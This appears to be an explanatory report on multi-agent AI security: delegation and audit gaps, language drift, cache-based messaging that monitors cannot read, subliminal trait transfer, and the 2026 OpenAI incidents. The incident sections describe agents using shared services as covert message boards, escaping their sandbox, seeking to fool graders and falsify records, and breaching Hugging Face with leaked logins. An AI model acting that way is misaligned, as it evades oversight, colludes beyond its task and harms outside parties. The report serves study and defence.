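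Authority can also grow as agents pass work on. The clerk, for example, may spend only 500 euros on freight, but the planning agent uses the company's shared key, which allows orders of up to 5,000 euros, and the logistics agent has an unlimited account with the customs vendor. Unless each request includes the clerk's limit, each company checks only whether its immediate client may place the order. An auditor would find that every check succeeded, although the clerk had no right to start the transaction. Yang and colleagues identify the loss of origin, purpose or scope along the chain as the central failure in such cases.

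Anbiaee and colleagues add that A2A doesn't set strict expiry times for login tokens and that the tokens often grant more access than a task needs. These are judgements about the design, not reports of observed thefts. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for connecting agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, proposes sending the delegating user's identifier along with the trace. An auditor could then see the clerk's name at the last hop, but that wouldn't prove the clerk had permission.

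A record of an approval can mislead in a similar way. When an agent pauses a task in AUTH_REQUIRED, the change of state gives it no new permissions. If it then receives a credential, it must not assume, according to Ghumare, that the credential also covers later messages on the same task. A log in which the task goes from AUTH_REQUIRED back to WORKING shows that work resumed, but not who approved what or for how long.

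An error can also look confirmed because several agents repeat it. For example, the declaration, the train booking and the invoice might all give 1,984 kilograms. If each document had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a thousand, but if they all copied one message with a 10% chance of being wrong, they would all be wrong one time in ten. Agents that share a model or a database can also make the same error without copying each other. Yang and colleagues therefore treat agreement alone as insufficient evidence that a claim has independent support.

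Copies also make an error harder to correct. The manufacturer can fix the declaration, but the logistics agent may have saved 1,984 kilograms in its memory as the usual weight of a pump shipment and may use it again next month. To remove the error, someone has to find every record derived from it. In the work that Yang and colleagues reviewed, researchers evaluated this kind of recovery less directly than ways to prevent or contain an attack.

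### Laboratory tests and real deployments

Most of the evidence for these weaknesses comes from laboratories. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly tested the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the set of agents stayed the same throughout a run. In the other two, agents could start a limited number of new ones under a single administrator. Ten works used deception games or negotiation exercises, and many others used artificial tasks with roles assigned in advance. Such tests provide little evidence about a chain in which a company's data reaches a vendor it has never heard of. Yang and colleagues caution that a weakness found in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems.

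The numbers are also difficult to compare because the thirteen works that calculated an "attack success rate" counted different events. Suppose an attack has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each message, and each run contains ten messages. The same system then has a success rate of 10% if we count messages, and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if we count runs with at least one success.

In studies of attacks on groups of agents, it is often unclear whether the other agents mattered. Of 21 works on attacks that researchers could also have tried on a single agent, only six compared the two. The attacks in the other 15 succeeded against a group, but might have succeeded just as often against one agent working alone.

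In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP, mainly by analyzing specifications and documented design decisions because the protocols had few public deployments. They scored the likelihood and impact of 12 vulnerabilities from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores, so a medium likelihood (2) and a high impact (3) gave 6, which counts as high risk. MCP and Agora generally came out as riskier than A2A, and ANP did best on identity. Other experts might score the same designs differently, and part of the analysis is out of date. It treats A2A's cards as unsigned, but version 1.0 supports signatures.

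Evidence from running systems is thinner and concerns missing information more than attacks. Eon found in production that its specialist agents did not receive the requesting user's identity through A2A. Ghumare reports that builders complain about observability, because one request can cross an A2A connection, a gateway and several MCP servers, each monitored separately. Both accounts describe gaps that arise in ordinary use, but neither shows how often these gaps prevent a company from explaining a failure.

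### Finding the agent and the step

With all the messages in hand, the investigator has a sequence of events, but she still has to establish what caused the error. Twenty of the 44 works in the audit by Yang and colleagues recorded full traces. Only one of those 20, Agent-BOM, provided an explicit graph of which events depended on which. For the weight, such a graph would be short:

```
900 kg in the manufacturer's request
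  -> 1,984 lb in the logistics company's freight system
    -> "total weight 1,984" in the message to the customs agent
      -> 1,984 kg in the declaration
```

Language models can help search longer records. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the logs of failed runs and asked them to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The models were considerably better at naming the agent than the step. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the tested models had the log of the whole run, which the manufacturer's investigator normally wouldn't have.

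A dependency graph also doesn't prove causation, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying the run with one element changed. The investigator could give the customs agent the same message with "lb" after the number. If the declaration then lists 900 kilograms, the missing unit mattered. She would have to repeat the test several times because a language model can respond differently to the same message. She would also need the customs vendor's model, prompt and tools as they were on the day of the original run.

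She could then leave the message as it was and instruct the customs agent to ask about any weight without a unit. If this also produces a correct declaration, either the logistics company or the customs vendor could have prevented the error. The replays can't show which company should have done so, because that depends on what the two had agreed about units.

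## Messages whose meaning a human reader cannot see

An investigator who obtained the message behind the wrong customs declaration could read it, even though it lacked a unit. In other cases, a monitor may have every message in an exchange and still not know what the agents communicated. Agents that train together can develop a shorthand, one model can pass another its internal numbers instead of text, and data that looks ordinary can change a model that trains on it.

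### Shorthand that agents learn together

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate over how to divide a set of items, and the bots began using shorthand. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper on the project, reports that the bots negotiated much better when trained to maximise their goals than when trained to write what a person would probably write. Training for goals rewarded only the deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said the team had included no reward for speaking as a normal person would, according to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017). In an example from Fortune (2026), a bot would write "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest.

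Fortune explains that Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they adjusted the training and carried on. Several newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) points out that the bots were never part of a product that Facebook's users could reach.

Researchers call this *language drift*. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) defines it as the gradual loss of a language's grammar and meaning when training maximises reward on a task. A simple formula shows why it happens. Let *R* be the reward for the task, *n* the number of words the agents exchange and *c* the cost of each word. Training that maximises

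*R* − *cn*

favours dropping any word that adds less than *c* to the reward. "Please" would go early, and so might a unit that the other agent has learned to assume. Even if words cost nothing, *R* alone gives the agents no reason to keep to English, which was the gap in Facebook's training. One remedy adds a penalty:

*R* − *cn* − *βD*,

where *D* measures how far the agent's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. If *β* is too small, the language still drifts, and if it is too large, the agents learn little about the task.

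Agents that start out communicating in human language can still drift away from it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which such agents drifted substantially once they trained on a non-linguistic reward. It also warns that joint training can change the concepts behind the words to suit the agents rather than human readers, in which case a dictionary would be of limited help. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes these private codes as efficient but opaque, and attempts to translate them back as still unreliable. It also cites evidence of the same pressure toward private codes inside single models, which matters for any monitor that reads a chain of thought.

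Agents trained separately are less likely to exchange messages that humans can't read, because neither has learned the other's code. If the planning agent had picked up a shorthand by training with copies of itself, the logistics agent would probably misread it, and the manufacturer would have a commercial reason to remove it. Using human language also seems to help agents work with new partners. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes work in which agents adapted better to new partners if they had learned human-defined descriptions of what they observed than if they had invented their own code.

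Separately trained agents can still negotiate a compact format, as Agora allows, but its Protocol Document is a text that an auditor can request. A code learned in training has no such document, so drift is mainly a concern within a company that trains its agents together. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. The most relevant case outside them is the wording on the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised in 2026.

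### Internal states in place of text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Each layer also computes a *key* and a *value*, which let the model use information from that token when it processes later ones. The model stores the keys and values in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

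When one agent writes to another, the sender converts its internal numbers into words, one token at a time, and the receiver converts the words back into its own numbers. In *latent communication*, the sender passes some of its numbers directly. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods, some of which send hidden states and others the cache.

Sending hidden states instead of text is attractive mainly because generating text is slow. Text also discards information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits. This comparison overstates the difference, because a message can contain many tokens and the receiver may have no use for most of the hidden state's bits. Still, the logistics agent's message might contain only the word "rail", while its hidden state also reflects that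 road was a close second.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built a system that works between models of different families. It has a *sharer*, which supplies information, and a *receiver*, which answers a question:

1. Both models read the question, and each fills its own cache.
2. A separately trained network, the *fuser*, converts the sharer's cache into a form the receiver can use.
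3. The fuser adds the result to the receiver's cache, layer by layer. A learned switch for each layer lets the addition in or keeps it out.
4. The receiver writes its answer from the combined cache.

When the models exchange caches instead of text, the sharer writes nothing, so its transcript would contain the question but no message. In one timed test, the exchange took 1,596 milliseconds with text, including 1,312 for the sharer to write 80 tokens. With caches, the exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

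Connecting models from different families takes extra work because one model may treat "Rotterdam" as a single token while another splits it into three. The researchers therefore turned each of the receiver's tokens back into text, split that text with the sharer's tokenizer, and chose the sharer's token that covered most of it. The models may also have different numbers of layers, so the researchers paired the two models' layers in order, starting from the last. They then trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples while leaving both models unchanged.

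The receiver in the main tests was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that averaged 37.0% on four multiple-choice tests by itself. With help from three different sharers, it did better:

| Sharer | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with caches | Time with text | Time with caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 s | 0.35 s |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 s | 0.40 s |

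The large saving in the last row is partly because Qwen3-4B-Base often failed to follow its instructions and wrote at great length. The accuracy comparison is also uneven, because the fuser was trained and the text exchange was not. With Qwen3-0.6B as its own sharer and a fuser trained in the same way, the average was 46.4%, only about 1.5 points below the result with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on a different model's knowledge. The evidence for speed is stronger. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), in which agents send hidden states instead of caches, reports up to 24 times less communication delay after compressing each message to the length of eight tokens.

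Speed depends on where the models run. Liu gives the condition under which sending internal states saves time:

*t*(saved) > *t*(setup) + *S*/*B* + *t*(align) + *t*(inject).

Here *S* is the size of what the sender transmits and *B* is the speed of the connection. The last two terms are the times needed to convert the numbers and insert them into the receiver. Suppose a cache is 500 megabytes and saves 1.3 seconds of writing. Over a connection inside a data centre at 50 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes a hundredth of a second. Over an internet connection at 50 megabytes a second, it takes ten seconds, so plain text would be faster.

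This makes latent communication a poor fit for the shipment to Zurich. Both companies would have to expose their models' internals, which A2A is designed to keep hidden, and the logistics agent's cache might reveal other customers' rates. Somebody would also have to train a fuser for each pair of models in each direction, so 20 models would need 20 × 19 = 380 fusers. Most of the methods in Liu's survey avoid this training by assuming that the sender and receiver are the same model, so their numbers already match. Liu recommends ordinary language for communication between organisations and wherever people need to review the messages.

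A company that runs many copies of one model has the most to gain from having them send each other caches, but it could become unable to read most of what they exchange. It could store every cache, but a monitor would see only numbers. Liu cites evidence that checks on the surrounding text alone can miss tampering with a cache. The published results so far come mainly from benchmarks in which researchers controlled both models.

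### Traits carried by unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a *student* model trained on data produced by a *teacher* model can pick up the teacher's preferences, even when the data have nothing to do with those preferences. They named this effect *subliminal learning*. It happens without anyone hiding anything in the data on purpose. Agents could in principle also deliberately conceal messages in text that looks ordinary.

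Others have repeated the experiment, including van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000. They then trained a student, which started as the same model as the teacher, on these replies without showing it the teacher's instructions. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instructions. Finally, they asked both students for their favourite animal.

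They confirmed the original finding and extended it to preferences for people. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the student trained on a Trump-loving teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. This was an extreme case. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that loved the animal made the student name it less often, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

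A monitor that inspected the numbers would have found almost nothing unusual. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the number lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, which means that, given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's list 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

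Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about models that start with the same parameters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how such changes affect a model's outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

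δ = *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ.

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀδ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If that change affects the outputs at all, the step moves the student partly in the same direction, even though the training data concern only numbers.

The proof covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it applies near the shared starting point and guarantees only the first training step, while real training takes many. The proof also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but in the animal experiment the teacher only received an instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help address this second limitation. They found that the instruction acts much like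 adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's hidden states, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

The vector also helps explain why the effect rarely crosses between models. Two models may each have a direction in their hidden states that corresponds to cats, but these directions have different side effects on the random numbers the models write. Blank and colleagues found that steering the model OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that a similarly prompted Qwen had written.

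#### How fragile the effect is

Small changes to training can suppress subliminal learning. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the effect to a few positions in the data where teacher models with different biases would have written different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found the same gap when they trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A fully trained student named the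 cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest possible add-on did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. The effect is therefore not specific to LoRA, and a data set that looks harmless in a small test may be harmful at full scale.

Nief and colleagues also trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The training included the standard instruction that tells Qwen its name and maker. In one configuration, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9% when it was absent. An auditor who tested the student without the instruction could easily miss most of the change.

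#### Different models and more serious traits

The original experiments found no transfer between models with different bases, but later work suggests that the limit is less strict. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once at that scale. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler network that classifies handwritten digits. They found in *Learning Through Noise* that teacher and student needed compatible output layers but not closely matched starting parameters.

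Hidden traits pass between model families more readily through text than through numbers, probably because text contains faint clues. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of answers from a teacher model told to favour Catholicism. Filters had removed the visible references to Catholicism, but about one answer in two hundred still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model used as a filter rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words, so careful reading can catch some of what passes between unrelated models.

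*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher model can also pass on traits more complex than a harmless preference for an animal. One teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of such questions and never for questions with a man's name. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. However, ordinary written answers were enough to pass on a skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that counted letters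 well.

One model can pass a preference to another without writing anything that the other reads. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge model that had a favourite animal to score lists of invented words or numbers written by a student model, then trained the student on the scores. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, this training measurably shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from another model family.

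All these effects require training. Reading a price from the logistics agent doesn't change the planning agent's parameters, so the planning agent cannot acquire a preference in this way. The risk arises if the manufacturer later trains its next planning agent on thousands of the logistics agent's saved replies. If both companies built their agents from the same open model, this training might transfer a preference for one haulier. The manufacturer may not know whether the agents share a base model, because an Agent Card need not name the model behind the agent.

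That example is hypothetical. In the experiments, researchers gave the teachers their traits on purpose and usually chose a matching student, so the results don't show how often traits spread this way through the data that companies train on.

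## Channels that agents improvised: the OpenAI incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left messages for one another in shared services: an internal package store, from which the agents installed software, and public websites, chiefly a German wiki. Most of the messages were text that a person could read but not always understand. OpenAI had not provided either place for agents to communicate, so both were unsanctioned channels.

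The package store case ended in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it, and METR published the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at the company. Most of what is known about the wiki case comes from outsiders who worked from public edit histories.

### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in closed environments. Many of the agents shared one copy of Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, so they could install what they needed without open internet access.

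On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file in the store. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file of protein data reasoned that another agent might have it, and deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found similar notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

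By 26 May, agents had used a security flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission, but the activity continued. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store while taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. METR read the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes did this first. That agent had also found a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

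A security alert followed on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI found signs of the break-in the next day, took the store offline and revoked the agents' logins. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

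These repairs closed the routes that the agents had used to gain control. However, agents still shared a single store, and many would still receive tasks they could not complete. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it about a week earlier. The company concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

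### The rebuilt board

The new channel took less than a day to appear. The first of the runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were communicating through the store again. At about 23:00, an agent that had not seen those exchanges started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the rest of the program ignored the output of the faulty code it was supposed to exploit. Its first message included the words

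```
HELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The second and third terms identify the task. "No consumer" means that nothing uses the faulty code's output. This is compressed English, closer to a telegram than to the repetitive shorthand of Facebook's negotiating bots. Entries on the board had a length limit, which could explain much of the compression without any language drift in training. But METR noticed that other agents often immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks.

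Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR sorted them with automatic rules:

| Type of message, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

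The rows total about 75,400. Counting raw entries would give roughly 1.2 million, because agents sent each file in hundreds or thousands of pieces.

The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those running. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands in these experiments, and the ones that joined had mostly got stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives

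(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The chance that an agent joined the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's targets cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that went unsolved. Both figures can be right if models sometimes got the correct answer to one of these tasks by an unintended route.

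### From cheating on a test to attacking Hugging Face

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a *flag*, a piece of data that is supposed to be out of reach until the agent breaks into its target. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way.

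Hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool a kind of grader that OpenAI did not use. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, interfere with the grading, and falsify the record of what they had done. METR points out that they could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

Agents inferred that Hugging Face might host data from earlier runs of similar tests, which could reveal how the grading worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Other agents repeated and extended the attack, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on the company's systems.

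According to OpenAI, agents started with a single compromised worker and gained administrator access to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR counts about 700 agents in the attack, or 58% of the 1,200. That percentage understates how readily agents joined, because many of the 1,200 were probably not running at the time. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

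The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

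On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation. Staff then found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the logins while responding to its breach. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May.

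### How the agents coordinated

The board began as a place to ask for help and acquired rules as it grew. Agents named themselves, often after their task number, and put the sender's and recipient's names in their messages. METR counted 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents. By checking transcripts, METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and it found that a name usually belonged to one agent.

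As the list of messages became unwieldy, agents set up mailboxes. The first clear example is from the evening of 9 July, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently and told others where to leave replies. A third agent saw a mailbox in use and copied the practice in its reasoning. By 13 July, mailboxes held or received about 19,500 messages. The spread resembles the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, except that here the agents also invented the options.

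An agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] (part of the name is redacted) did more than any other to organise the early work. It arrived about ten hours after the main board opened, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget for working on it. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and PHASEONE[big] began to hand out assignments. Recipients often passed parts of them on, which created delegation chains that no operator had set up.

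PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, but only about 10% of the total during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators took over. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The attack on Hugging Face had other leaders, who assigned agents to separate "lanes". So the board had influential members, but stopping any one of them would probably not have stopped the work.

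Agents also developed words for managing shared resources. They called the agent responsible for a resource its *owner*, and used HOLD to ask others to leave a resource alone and VETO to object to a proposed action. In one case, a file that only agent B was supposed to change disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D, which had a copy, looked at how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D, and left D in charge of the file.

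Nothing enforced these rules, and they sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD, which was only a request, like a cancellation in A2A.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an unwanted action. Agents responded by cryptographically signing important messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. As with signed Agent Cards, a valid signature tied a message to a key but did not establish the key holder's authority. In at least one case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

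Within five days, the agents had their own versions of addresses, assigned work, and sender verification, all of which a protocol such as A2A provides. They began without a protocol and added each convention when its absence caused trouble.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent performing them. For example, an agent might disable its own target to see whether an easier one would replace it, and would almost certainly fail its task if none did. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find volunteers for these experiments, preferably agents with little of their budget left.

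Recruiters could be insistent. METR describes an agent called KAM1196A that promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had little to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote in its chain of thought that the likely benefit to the group favoured going ahead, and it appears to have decided to do so.

In another case, agent 53927 agreed to test a method that might restart its environment or crash it permanently. It announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The group learned from the loss, which an agent working alone could not have done.

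The volunteers often gave up less than it appears, though their behavior looks like altruism and the agents sometimes used that word. Many had nearly exhausted their budgets, and many had already seen the flag for their task, which they thought would disqualify them. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" before it agreed.

Agent 49903 had proposed a way to collect information about the grading at the end of a run. Other agents tried it, but Agent 49903 removed its own experiment minutes before submitting. It had estimated that a more ambitious version would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of failing its task.

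Narrow self-interest does not fully explain the agents' behavior, however, because they routinely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. METR saw only a few explicit trades and did not notice any agents using others' work without contributing.

### The reasons the agents gave

An agent's stated reasons come from its chain of thought. METR had AI models search for them in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

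| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Logins and shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grading. METR's labels give understanding the grading as the primary motive for about 60% of the sample and obtaining solutions or records for 30%, though METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since almost every agent expressed both interests and a record of an earlier run could help with either.

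Agents often wrote about their "peers" and the "collective", but only about a fifth gave helping them as a reason for this step (last row), fewer than their cooperation on the board might suggest. Many had no clear account of how the attack would help anyone. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to look.

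The agents recognised that the attack was not part of their assignment. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, but such refusals were rare. A third wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It treated the other agents' conduct as a reason to go on, without arguing that the attack was permitted.

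The group could also restrain its members. One agent had access to somebody's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first complied. The veto restricted the agents' methods but did not bring them back within the rules, since both were using a system they had no right to use. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the activity, and none that tried.

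### How training reinforced improvised communication

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent launch other agents and divide a task among them. In rare cases during training, agents that did not have the tool found other ways to communicate, and OpenAI believes this habit spread from the training with the tool. Typically, an agent wrote something into a shared service as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent found the text, inferred that it was not alone, and replied. OpenAI gives an invented example in which an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

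Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward with probability *q*₀ when it works alone and *q*₁ when it can read other agents' notes. Training will tend to favour looking for notes more strongly as the difference *q*₁ − *q*₀ grows. If a missing file makes the task impossible to complete alone, *q*₀ is close to zero, so even moderately useful notes give a clear advantage.

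This explains why agents read notes, but it explains less well why they wrote them. An agent that shares an answer benefits only if it gets something useful back before its run ends. OpenAI's explanation for the writing is that helping other agents had been beneficial with the official tool, and the models may have applied that lesson to agents with separate tasks.

Training also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in other ways. One task required a social media post to show a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal research model and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

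The same review gives more mixed evidence about communication. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. If reward had strengthened the habit generally, the overall rate should probably have risen too. The figures fit better with training that made an existing habit more effective. A stronger test would be to train the same model without the collaboration tool and see whether improvised channels still appeared. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

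The dates partly support this. Even though OpenAI had erased the first board's messages, the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July used the internal model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access existed.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. That combination may well be rare, but researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise several kinds of message boards since at least May, and some of OpenAI's agents were doing so on the public web.

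### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak.

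Simon Willison's weblog gives a timeline of what followed. The agents began by posting collections of links, which a human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, made backup copies and posted a notice telling others where to find them. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, before a last burst on another subject on 1 and 2 July.

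Much of the content resembled the early messages in the package store. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes agents trading answers to a timed test. As activity grew in June, they began to address one another and share ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that some posts discussed attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators.

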